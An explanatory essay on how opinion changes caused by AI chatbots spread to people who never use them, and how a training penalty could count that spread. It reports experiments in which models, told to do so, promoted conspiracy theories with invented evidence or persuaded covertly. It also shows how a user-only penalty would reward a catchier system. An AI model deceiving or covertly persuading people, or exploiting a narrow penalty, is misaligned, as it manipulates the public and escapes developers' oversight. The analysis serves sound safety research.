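# How AI-Induced Opinion Change Spreads to People Who Do Not Use AI, and How a Penalty Could Count It

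## How AI influence reaches people who do not use AI

AI systems such as chatbots and writing assistants can change their users' opinions. Those users talk to others, so part of the change spreads to people who have never used these systems. Anyone who wants to measure how much a system changes public opinion, or to train one that changes it less, has to estimate this spread too.

In a hypothetical example, Anna has no firm view on whether her region should build a nuclear power station. On a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), she is at 0.50. She asks a chatbot about it, finds the answers convincing and moves to 0.60. At dinner she argues for the power station with her father, who has never used the chatbot, and he moves from 0.50 to 0.52. The company that runs the chatbot has a record of Anna's conversation with it, but not of her conversation with her father.

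There is good evidence that AI can change the opinions of people who use it. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment in which voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points in her favour, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump bot moved more than two points in his. Researchers have paid much less attention to how users pass their changed opinions on to people who do not use AI. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, criticize earlier work for studying only one person alone with a model.

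### Four routes

AI influence most obviously reaches people who do not use AI through conversation, when a user repeats an argument or a figure from the system to a parent or a colleague. The retelling is shorter and perhaps garbled, but it comes from someone the listener knows. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cautions that its persuaders and their audience were strangers, and that relationships can make a message unusually effective. Without measurement, we can't tell whether a user's father might change his mind less than she did, because he hears a worse version of the argument, or more, because he hears it from his daughter.

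People who learn about politics from chatbots can repeat what they learn to people who do not use AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million chatbot conversations from public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages that users sent, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, and only 9.4% voiced an opinion or argued. Among conversations that users had chosen to publish through a share link, 18.7% were political. The datasets are not a representative sample of AI users, but the conversations people share may be much more political than those they keep private.

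AI can also influence people who do not use it through text it has edited for others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who drafts a mild post about AI in education, clicks an "Improve my post" button and publishes a livelier, more strongly approving version. LinkedIn offered such a feature for more than two years before withdrawing it. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had language models rewrite real posts on contested topics, the models shifted the posts' stance on most topics, even when told to preserve the meaning.

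This route works even if the user never changes her mind. Anna could stay at 0.60 while her post reads as if someone at 0.70 wrote it. Her readers respond to the post, but a survey of Anna would show no change. It is hard to say how much political text spreads influence this way. Writing and editing make up 13.0% of the political messages in Zu's data, but that figure includes letters to officials and complaints to agencies, which may have only one reader.

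On some platforms, anyone can read the AI's answers. Users of X can tag the platform's assistant, Grok, under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies in the thread. *@Grok Is This True?* counts more than 1.5 million such English-language requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests were still common in early 2026. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10% random sample of the Grok requests from January and February 2026 that used a few set phrases, such as "is this true". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies nearly half a million in two months.

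An onlooker who reads such a reply without asking anything is a non-user reading text written by AI. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reading AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Most replies have few onlookers, however. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 requests and replies from the spring of 2025, and the median reply had 44 impressions (appearances on someone's screen) and no likes. A few replies could still have enormous audiences without changing the median, and the effect on public opinion depends on the total audience.

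Finally, using AI can change which people a user listens to. Proma and colleagues put 1,265 people into online groups where they rated political statements as true or false, saw three responses from others and then chose three accounts to follow. In some groups, one of the responses came from a chatbot that gave accurate information. People in those groups followed humans whose ratings were more accurate, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), compared with 2.02 in the groups without a chatbot.

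Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. To avoid counting the chatbot, Proma and colleagues dropped the most accurate account that each person followed. This often removed the chatbot when one was present, but when there was no chatbot, it always removed the best-informed human, which made the remaining humans look worse.

People can keep following accounts that an AI system led them to after they stop using the system. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied a recommender, an AI that selects posts, rather than a chatbot. In 2023, the researchers paid X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one. The algorithm's feed led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. Users' political attitudes shifted when the algorithm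 was switched on but did not shift back when it was switched off. Similarly, Anna could delete her chatbot and still relay to her father what her new contacts say. A test that only switches a system off and looks for a difference would miss this lasting influence.

### Users, non-users and three effects

From here on, a user is a person who interacts directly with the AI system. A non-user never interacts with it but may hear or read what its users say, including text the system has edited. Anna is a user and her father is a non-user.

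The direct effect is how much using the system changes a person when the share of users around them stays the same. For Anna, it is the difference between using the chatbot and not using it, in a town where the same number of other people use it. The spillover effect is how much other people's use changes non-users, such as the father's change of 0.02. The overall effect is the average change across all users and non-users, compared with the same population without the system.

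The direct effect alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a chatbot persuades the half of a town that uses it, and those users then persuade the other half just as thoroughly in conversation. Users and non-users now hold the same opinions, so comparing them gives a direct effect of zero, even though the whole town's opinions have changed.

A person is a "non-user" only with respect to a particular system and topic. More than a billion people now use AI, and Anna's father may well ask a rival company's chatbot for recipes every week. He is still a non-user when the question is how Anna's chatbot affects opinion on nuclear power. If he used Anna's chatbot only for recipes, he would be a user of the system but still a non-user for the nuclear question. Such people are probably common, since Zu cites survey evidence that only a small minority of Americans report using chatbots for news or political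 information. Because the term is defined for one system, the comparison is with a world that lacks that system but still has all the others.

### The two-step flow of communication

The idea that media reach many people through other people dates from the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign and published the results as *The People's Choice* (1944). They found that conversation influenced voters more than the political press did, and that much of this influence came from some of the voters. In *His Master's Voice*, Katz (2022) recalled the resulting suspicion that these everyday "opinion leaders" were better informed about political messages in the media than the people they influenced.

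That suspicion led to the theory of a two-step flow. Ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders and "from these to the less active sections ...", as Elihu Katz put it in his review of the evidence, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957). Katz and Lazarsfeld had developed the theory in *Personal Influence* (1955), for which researchers asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, who and what had shaped their decisions. Decades later, *No Need to Watch*, by Druckman, Levendusky and McLain, reproduced the pattern in a laboratory with partisan television.

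Critics have objected to the theory from early on, mainly because much news reaches people directly. In 2006 Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim proposed a "one-step flow", in which technology delivers material suited to each person, with no opinion leader in between. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026), a study of Italian Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, found signs of both patterns, with some users getting news directly from its sources and others getting it through political leaders.

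A chatbot fits both descriptions, because it answers each user directly in one step, and the user may then pass the answer on to other people in a second. But a researcher in 1940 could listen to the broadcast, whereas a chatbot gives each user a different message in private. Opinion leaders also used to be people with an unusual interest in politics, but now anyone can consult a chatbot just before a conversation. AI-edited posts and public AI replies fit these descriptions even less well, because the AI's words can reach a non-user without first persuading anybody.

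### Charging the system for the change

Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a score for how well the system did its task, which training then pushes upwards. A score for the task alone leaves out everything else. A delivery robot that earns reward only for speed has no reason to go round the flowerbed. A side-effect penalty is an amount that the developer subtracts from the reward for changes the system causes beyond its task:

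*final score = task reward − c × (measured change from the baseline)*

The number *c* sets the strength of the penalty. When *c* is zero, there is no penalty for side effects, but when it is very large, the best-scoring policy may be to do nothing useful. The formula by itself also penalizes every change in the same way, including a change towards the truth, so whoever writes the penalty has to decide whether they want that.

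The baseline is what would have happened if the system had not acted. Anna might have changed her mind anyway. If, without the chatbot, she would have read a newspaper article and ended at 0.56, then the chatbot caused only 0.04 of her 0.10 shift. Nobody can determine this figure from a chat log. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves open how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it occurs where there would have been none. Without knowing this, researchers cannot infer the net effect on society from the effect of one conversation.

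The measured size of an AI's influence depends on whose opinions are counted. In a hypothetical case, 100 users each move by 0.10 in the same direction, and each of them moves three non-users by 0.02. Assume that no non-user hears from two users, that users do not influence one another, and that nobody would have moved without the AI. The users contribute 100 × 0.10 = 10, and the 300 non-users contribute 300 × 0.02 = 6. The total is 16, an average of 0.04 across all 400 people, but a penalty that covers only users counts only 10 of that 16.

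Raising *c* by 60% would make up the difference only if every version of the system spilled over in the same proportion. A second version might do the task equally well but use slightly weaker, much catchier arguments, so that users move by 0.08 and each user moves three non-users by 0.05. Users would then contribute 8 and non-users 15, for a total of 23. The penalty on users would fall from 10*c* to 8*c*, even though the total opinion change had grown by almost half. Training would favour the catchier version at any positive value of *c*, and more strongly as *c* increased.

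To count the missing influence on people who do not use AI, an analyst has to start with how far users' opinions move, what users pass on, and what earlier studies found about people who never saw the original message. Experiments in which participants influence one another can then measure how far a particular system's influence spreads beyond its users. No experiment covers a whole society, so the analyst projects the results with models of opinion change, including models that place the AI between people who are talking to each other. The penalty then uses these estimates, and a separate team should look for ways it fails.

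## Measuring the change in users and what they pass on

Anna's father can only hear what Anna took away from the chatbot, so an estimate of spillover starts with how much users' opinions change. AI-edited posts are an exception. Published estimates of the change in users differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether researchers made people discuss a topic or waited for it to come up.

### Forced and natural exposure

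Most experiments on AI persuasion use forced exposure, in which the researchers pick the topic and start the conversation. Under natural exposure, people use a chatbot for their own purposes, and it can influence their view of nuclear power, for example, only if that topic comes up.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared stealth and open persuasion by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without announcing that it was doing so. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers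 are spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

If opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25, these figures mean that the stealth chatbot moved the average user by less than 0.01 and the overt conversation by 0.09. Anna's shift of 0.10 is about what an overt conversation would produce, but she is not typical of users.

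The stealth figure depends on both how often the topic came up and how persuasive the chatbot's arguments were when it did. If those arguments were as persuasive as the overt conversation, the two results would imply that only about 9% of users encountered them (0.034 ÷ 0.36). If they were weaker, more users encountered them and each changed their opinion less. These two cases could lead to very different amounts of spillover, since a few people who have changed their minds a lot may say more to others about the topic than many people who have hardly changed theirs. An analyst who runs such an experiment should therefore record each time the topic comes up, as well as the average shift.

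Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) make the same separation in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, using an older idea from political science that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive, raising support for immigrants' access to education and benefits by 0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues concluded that the limit on a chatbot's political influence was the difficulty of getting voters to talk to it.

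More recent models do better at the second step. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* analyses 18,978 conversations in total. In its attitude experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. In the first two of these experiments, AI moved them about 14 points further than an unrelated chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters and 4.7 for randomly recruited laypeople. The debaters did worse than AI even though they had helped choose the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. But the participants had signed up to take part, and in the first experiment the typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers concede such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

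In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside studies, and cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections whose chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. If every voter who replied had moved by Kalla's 0.36 standard deviations, the average shift across everyone targeted would have been only 0.006 standard deviations. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads, did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, much weaker than Kalla's randomized comparison, because many other things move voters and an ad isn't a conversation.

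The right figure for a spillover estimate depends on whom the estimate covers. For all users of a general-purpose chatbot, the natural-exposure figure is the better starting point. It already reflects the share of users who discuss the topic, so the analyst should not multiply it by that share again. The forced-exposure figure fits people who have a long conversation about the topic, as Anna did, so the analyst has to multiply it by the share of users who have one. That share may be tiny, since few of the conversations in Zu's data were political, and nuclear power would account for a small part of those. For a campaign's chatbot, the share is the fraction of voters who reply and keep talking. The 14-point figure is most useful as an upper limit on the damage a deliberately persuasive system could do if people listened to it.

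Even the natural-exposure figure doesn't quite fit an ordinary chatbot, because Kalla's stealth chatbot had instructions to persuade. The comparison group used an unmodified chatbot, so any influence ordinary chatbots have on opinion cancels out of the result. To penalize an ordinary system for its side effects, a developer needs a comparison group without that system. The stealth chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, so its effect on the sample's average opinion could have been close to zero even if everyone's opinion had shifted. A chatbot with a consistent lean would push everyone the same way, and its users' shifts would add up.

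### How long the change lasts

A user can pass on a changed opinion only while she still holds it. Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five weeks and found that the chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 points, so 57% of it remained. The video's effect faded at almost exactly the same rate.

The longest follow-up so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, 2,782 people from its attitude experiments re-rated the policies, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is distinguishable from zero but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

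A single half-life describes this fading poorly across the two experiments. Chen and colleagues' figures would give a half-life of about six weeks, which would leave less than 1% of the effect after ten months, but the later experiment found far more. The experiments used different models, topics and countries, so they can't be joined into one curve with any confidence. Still, they fit a pattern in which most of the change fades within months and a small part stays. Assuming a constant half-life could miss that part, while using the immediate effect for a whole year would greatly exaggerate the total.

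Fading also narrows the gap between Kalla's two results. If an overt conversation lost its effect at the rate seen in the British experiments, the effect would shrink from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.05 after ten months. Stealth persuasion would presumably fade too once it stopped, but a chatbot that people use every week can keep renewing it. Timing also affects spillover, since Anna will pass on much more of her change if she sees her father that weekend than if she next sees him at Christmas.

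### What users write after a conversation

Someone whose mind has been changed may not tell anyone. The best evidence on this comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In the last of its four experiments, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, wrote a social media post about it and said how likely they would be to share the post publicly. Each then talked with one of four leading models of the time, which were instructed to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards the participants rated their belief again, wrote a new post and said how likely they would be to share that one.

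Three of the models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when they argued against it. When instructed to promote the theories, the fourth model, GPT-5.2, instead argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell.

The posts followed a different pattern. Costello and colleagues had five AI models rate each post's stance, and checked the ratings against human judgement. They counted participants as willing to post in favour of the theory if their post supported it and their stated likelihood of sharing it was above 50. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory had much smaller effects, as the table shows.

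| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, although those for Claude and Grok came close. Only a fraction of the participants were assigned to each model, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and it does not show that people never pass on false beliefs they get from an AI. The size of the asymmetry also depends on which conversations are counted. Across all conversations, arguing against the theories changed posts 28 times as much as arguing for them, but that figure includes GPT-5.2's refusals, which pulled the average effect of arguing for them towards zero. Among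 conversations in which the models did as instructed, the ratio was about three, which is the better figure for a model that follows instructions to mislead.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who hears good objections to a theory may become less willing to post about it while still half believing it. The asymmetry was just as large among participants whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Changes in belief and changes in posting were only moderately correlated (0.41 when the AI promoted the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it), so a developer who measures only belief will be poor at predicting what users say.

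AI influence on ordinary political opinions may still spread to other people. Nearly all the theories in these experiments were false, and a person who posts one risks looking foolish. Anna doesn't run that risk when she says her region should build a power station, because plenty of respectable people agree with her. Her case may be closer to the debunking conversations, which people were happy to post about, or it may be different from both. An analyst should measure separately, for each topic and each direction of change, how readily users pass the change on.

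### What a mock post can and cannot measure

Costello and colleagues used mock posts because it would have been unethical to get people to publish conspiracy theories. The posts show which side a person would take in public, and they come from the same people whose beliefs were measured. Costello and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that stated intentions to share track real sharing reasonably well. They argue that participants weren't simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because that pressure should have changed posts as well as beliefs. Conversations promoting a theory substantially changed only beliefs.

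But everyone in the experiment wrote a post because the researchers asked for one. Outside the experiment, most people who change their minds about a conspiracy theory will never write about it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what users would say than of how often they would say it. The researchers also measured the posts right after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh, and the posts had no readers.

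Public posts are also a poor measure of what people say in private. Anna might tell her father something at dinner that she would never post under her own name, and he can interrupt to ask where she heard it. If worry about reputation explains the asymmetry, the asymmetry could be weaker in private, and false claims could spread more easily between relatives than the posts indicate. The researchers can't test this by following participants home, because they rightly corrected the AI's false claims at the end of the experiment, which leaves no misled participants to observe. In the three earlier experiments, such corrections more than reversed the increase in belief wherever the researchers reported the result.

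For a harmless topic, researchers could contact users a few days after their conversation with the chatbot, ask whether they had discussed the topic with anyone, and have them write down or record what they said. They would need to ask a comparison group the same questions, because people also talk about politics when they haven't discussed it with a chatbot.

### What gets lost in retelling

When a user does bring up the topic, the listener gets a shortened version. In *Through the Grapevine* (2019), the political scientist Taylor Carlson followed information about the American economy from an official report to news articles, and from the articles to messages that ordinary people wrote for someone else. The messages contained much less information than the articles and more of their writers' political slant.

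The shrinking probably weakens the AI's influence, because much of the persuasion comes from facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect survived when the AI's replies were half as long, when participants knew that it wanted to change their minds, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. It dropped substantially only when the AI had to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. So a short retelling could still persuade well if it kept the decisive facts, but Carlson's results suggest that many retellings won't keep them.

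The British experiments give a rough idea of how much persuasive force might remain when users pass on an AI's arguments. One condition limited the AI to human message length and reply speed. Its replies shrank from about 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. It lost about 4 of its 14 points of persuasive effect, so around 70% remained. Randomly recruited laypeople, arguing in their own words, had about a third of the AI's effect.

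A retelling by someone like Anna might therefore keep between a third and 70% of the original force, if the listener gave it the same attention. At a family dinner, she is likely to make only one or two points before the conversation moves on, which would lower the share. Her father's trust in her could raise it. These experiments didn't involve anyone repeating an AI's argument, so this is only a plausible range to test.

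Slant is harder to handle than shrinkage. Suppose the chatbot gives Anna five arguments for nuclear power and two warnings about its cost. She tells her father the two arguments she found most striking and leaves out the warnings. He hears less than she did, but a more one-sided version, and he might even move further than she did. A friend who dislikes nuclear power could ask the same chatbot the same question and repeat only the warnings. An answer that favoured nuclear power would then push the friend's listeners against it. A single "share that survives" can't represent both cases. Researchers can check for slant by coding which claims appear in the retellings and which side each supports.

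### Fewer people to tell

AI use may also affect how often users talk to other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked access to the assistants and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from any device.

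People who stopped using AI for two weeks reported more frequent in-person interactions than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations. In daily surveys they also reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over the two weeks. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues.

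These results call for caution, partly because the participants reported their own social contact and knew which group they were in. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people who remained may not have been fully comparable. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for this. But they measured contact, not what people talked about, and a conversation about an unrelated topic is unlikely to change anyone's view of an issue like nuclear power.

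If the effect is real, people who use AI have fewer conversations through which its influence can reach non-users. Anna may have more to say about nuclear power but fewer chances to say it. Talking to fewer people could also make her easier for the chatbot to persuade, because she hears less from those who disagree with it.

This complicates any experiment that measures spillover by switching AI off. People who lose access stop getting the AI's arguments, but they may also start talking to more people. If their friends' opinions then change, the cause could be either the missing arguments or the extra conversations. Researchers can separate the two by recording how often participants talk about the topic, and with how many people. Zhao and colleagues' daily surveys already recorded how many people each participant had interacted with, so they would need only a question or two more to do this.

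### A worked estimate

The pieces combine into a simple formula for how much a user's change can be expected to move one of her contacts:

*expected shift in a contact = user's direct shift × chance that she raises the topic with that contact × share of the argument that survives retelling*

In an invented example, ten of a chatbot's 100 users have a long conversation with it about nuclear power and each move by 0.10, while the other 90 don't discuss it and don't move. Each user has three contacts who don't use the chatbot, and each contact knows only one user. Each of the ten who moved has a 50% chance of raising the topic with any given contact, and passes on a fifth of the argument when they do. The expected move for each of their contacts is therefore 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. The factor of 0.2 assumes that a listener who hears a fifth of the argument moves a fifth as far as the user did.

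The ten users change by a total of 10 × 0.10 = 1, and their 30 contacts change by a total of 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, so spillover adds 30% to the change in users. If the conversations took place five weeks later, when perhaps 57% of the users' shift remained, the contacts would add 0.17.

An analyst who multiplies averages taken across all 100 users can get a very different answer. Suppose the other 90 users raise nuclear power with a given contact only 5% of the time. The average direct shift is then 0.01, and the average chance of raising the topic is 9.5%. Multiplying these by the surviving share gives 0.00019 per contact, or 0.057 across all 300 contacts, less than a fifth of the correct total. This result is too low because the users who changed their minds are also more likely to raise the topic. The analyst should therefore multiply the factors for each user, or at least for each group of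 similar users, before averaging.

The formula also misses cases where a chatbot influences other people without changing its user's mind. If a conversation with the chatbot reminds a committed supporter of nuclear power how much she cares about the subject, she may talk about it more. Her direct shift is zero, so the formula gives zero, even though her friends now hear her opinion more often.

Uncertainty about the factors matters even more than the arithmetic. If the chance of raising the topic and the surviving share could each be half or double the assumed value, spillover in this example could add anywhere from 7.5% to 120% to the change in users. Daily surveys of users could narrow the range for the chance of raising the topic fairly cheaply, but researchers have to measure the listeners to narrow the range for the surviving share.

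## Evidence that changes reach people who were never exposed

Researchers have studied how partisan television, voting reminders, films with a social message and other older sources of influence affect people who were never exposed to the original message. In some experiments these people changed more than those who had seen the message, and in others they showed no detectable change. The results probably differ partly because some researchers arranged conversations with exposed people, while others let people choose whether to talk. No one seems to have measured this effect for AI chatbots yet.

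### Conversations about partisan television

The largest effects come from *No Need to Watch*, the laboratory experiment in which Druckman, Levendusky and McLain tested the two-step flow with partisan television. Of the 575 participants, some only watched partisan news, some watched nothing but discussed the issue with people who had watched, and a control group did neither. The researchers measured opinions on a seven-point scale.

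Compared with the control group, people who only watched the news moved 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. People who only heard about it by talking with others moved 1.74 points, about twice as much, if everyone in their group belonged to their own party, but 0.42 points, about half as much, if the group included both parties. Dividing by the scale's six steps converts these shifts to about 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

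If a chatbot's influence spread like this among like-minded friends, a penalty that covered only users would miss most of it. But all three figures depend on a control group of only 37 people. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the group's average would have a margin of error of about half a point, which is more than the whole effect in mixed groups. The 0.86-point gap between same-party talkers and people who only watched is more reliable than those figures because it doesn't depend on the control group.

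The broadcast may not have caused even that gap. People who already agree often become more extreme when they discuss an issue, even if none of them has learned anything new. The researchers had no groups that discussed the issue without anyone who had watched the broadcast, so they could not tell how much of the 1.74 points came from discussion alone. If such groups had moved by a hypothetical 1.20 points, the broadcast would account for only the remaining 0.54. A developer should likewise penalize a chatbot only for the change it adds to conversations that people would have had anyway.

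The researchers also measured opinions immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long second-hand changes last. They arranged the discussions too, as most experiments on AI persuasion arrange the conversation with the chatbot. This sets the chance of raising the topic to 100% in the formula for a contact's expected shift. The results are therefore evidence of how a conversation can affect opinions, but an analyst who uses them still has to estimate how often such conversations happen.

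### Voting reminders on Facebook

The best-known field evidence is about behaviour, not opinion. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) studied adult Americans who used Facebook on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million of them saw a banner that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the banner without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no banner. The researchers looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records.

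The banner with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without faces had no effect. Bond and colleagues then compared the friends of people who saw the banner with the friends of people who didn't. They counted a friendship as close if it ranked in the top fifth for interaction on the site, which gave the average user about ten close friends. For each close friend who saw the banner with faces, a user became 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Showing the banner to other friends had no detectable effect on the user. The researchers estimated that the banner brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

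The second number is much less certain than it looks. When the researchers simulated reshuffling who had seen the banner, chance alone usually produced effects between −0.18 and 0.17 points per close friend. The real result is just outside that range, and the estimate of 280,000 multiplies it by ten friends and millions of users.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found the same pattern with smaller effects. In 2010, people who saw the banner could also see posts in their feeds about friends who had voted. The 2012 experiment randomized the banner and the posts separately and matched 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both and 73.91% among people assigned to neither, a gap that could easily be chance. Adjusting for whether people had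 voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to the banner added 0.10 points to a user's chance of voting, while posts in friends' feeds had no detectable spillover.

Jones and colleagues concluded that for every person whom the messages mobilized directly, about two friends voted as well. They counted about five close friends per person, and an effect of 0.10 on each adds up to 0.50, about twice the direct effect of 0.24. But using the two ends of the direct effect's confidence interval, the estimate would range from one friend to 17. The ratio of spillover to direct effect is very unstable when the direct effect is small, and Kalla's results suggest that it may be small for everyday chatbot use too.

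Almost all of the friends in these experiments had seen the message themselves. About 98% of users saw the banner with faces in 2010, and in 2012 the researchers assigned 96% to both the banner and the posts. So the experiments mostly measured how people who had seen a reminder were affected when one more close friend saw it too, which is influence among users. The effect on people who never saw the reminder could be larger, because the news would be new to them, or smaller, because nothing on the screen would back up what the friend said.

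Voting is also easier to pass on than an opinion. Most people already approve of it, and a friend can remind them to vote in a few words. To change her father's mind about nuclear power, Anna has to remember an argument and make it convincingly.

The difference between close and ordinary friends seems more likely to apply to AI. Bond and colleagues estimated that ordinary Facebook friends produced 886,000 extra clicks on "I Voted", but found no sign that they produced any extra votes. A measure of a chatbot's influence based on likes and reposts might similarly count many people who only clicked.

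### Field experiments on attitudes

To find out whether changed attitudes spread, researchers need to survey people who didn't see the message but know someone who did. Wilke, Green and Cooper (2019), in *A Placebo Design to Detect Spillovers from an Education-Entertainment Experiment in Uganda*, did this with free film festivals in 56 rural villages in 2015 and 112 in 2016. They screened popular American films and, during the breaks, showed short dramas in the local language about teachers who don't turn up to work, the stigma around abortion, or violence against women. They randomly chose which dramas each village saw, if any.

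About two months after each festival, interviewers surveyed 7,965 randomly sampled villagers without revealing the survey's connection to the films. They asked about attendance only at the end. 1,492 people had gone to at least one screening, and 3,285 had not gone but had friends or family who did. Because every village had a festival, Wilke and colleagues could compare viewers' friends in villages that saw a given drama with viewers' friends in villages that didn't. The table shows the differences on scales from 0 to 1.

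| Attitude | Viewers | Viewers' friends and family | Everyone who did not attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to act when teachers are absent | +0.040 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Sees education as an important goal | +0.056 | +0.010 | −0.001 |
| Willing to act against violence against women | +0.047 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| Willing to help someone shunned after an abortion | +0.043 | −0.002 | −0.003 |

All four changes among viewers were statistically significant, but none of the changes among other people were. For example, women who saw the dramas about violence moved by 0.104, while women who did not see them but had friends or family in the audience moved by 0.010.

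The villages looked like good places to find spillover. Half the people surveyed in 2016 said they discussed village affairs with close neighbours almost every day, and most people had little other access to video. But the dramas interrupted a feature film, and Wilke and colleagues suggest that such grim subjects may have discouraged conversation. Viewers also watched together, so they may have talked about the dramas mainly with one another.

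A change near zero per person can still add up to a large effect across many people. On willingness to act when teachers are absent, the 1,492 viewers moved by 0.040 each, a total of about 60. The 6,473 people who did not attend moved by 0.001 each, with a margin of error of about 0.014 either way. A true change of 0.010 would be well within that margin and would total about 65, more than the viewers' total. A developer who reads such a result as proof of no spillover could leave out more than half of a system's effect.

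A trial of the television drama *Shuga* in urban Nigeria also failed to find spillover. Young people who watched the series learned more about HIV and became twice as likely to get tested for it, but the researchers did not detect a significant change in the behaviour of friends who hadn't watched.

At least one experiment has found that attitudes spread between people who live together. Bond (2018), in *Contagion in social attitudes about prejudice*, analysed a door-to-door campaign in which canvassers gave whoever answered either a message designed to reduce prejudice against transgender people or a message about recycling. Bond concluded that the first message probably reduced prejudice among other members of the household as well. People might well tell their housemates about a stranger who came to talk about prejudice. But some housemates may also have overheard the conversation at the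 door, in which case they were exposed to the message directly.

Knowledge seems to spread a little, even when people have reason to keep quiet. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and encouraged some of them to read foreign news. The students who read it learned about politically sensitive events and changed some of their attitudes. An informed student passed news of a typical event on to a roommate without access only about one time in eight.

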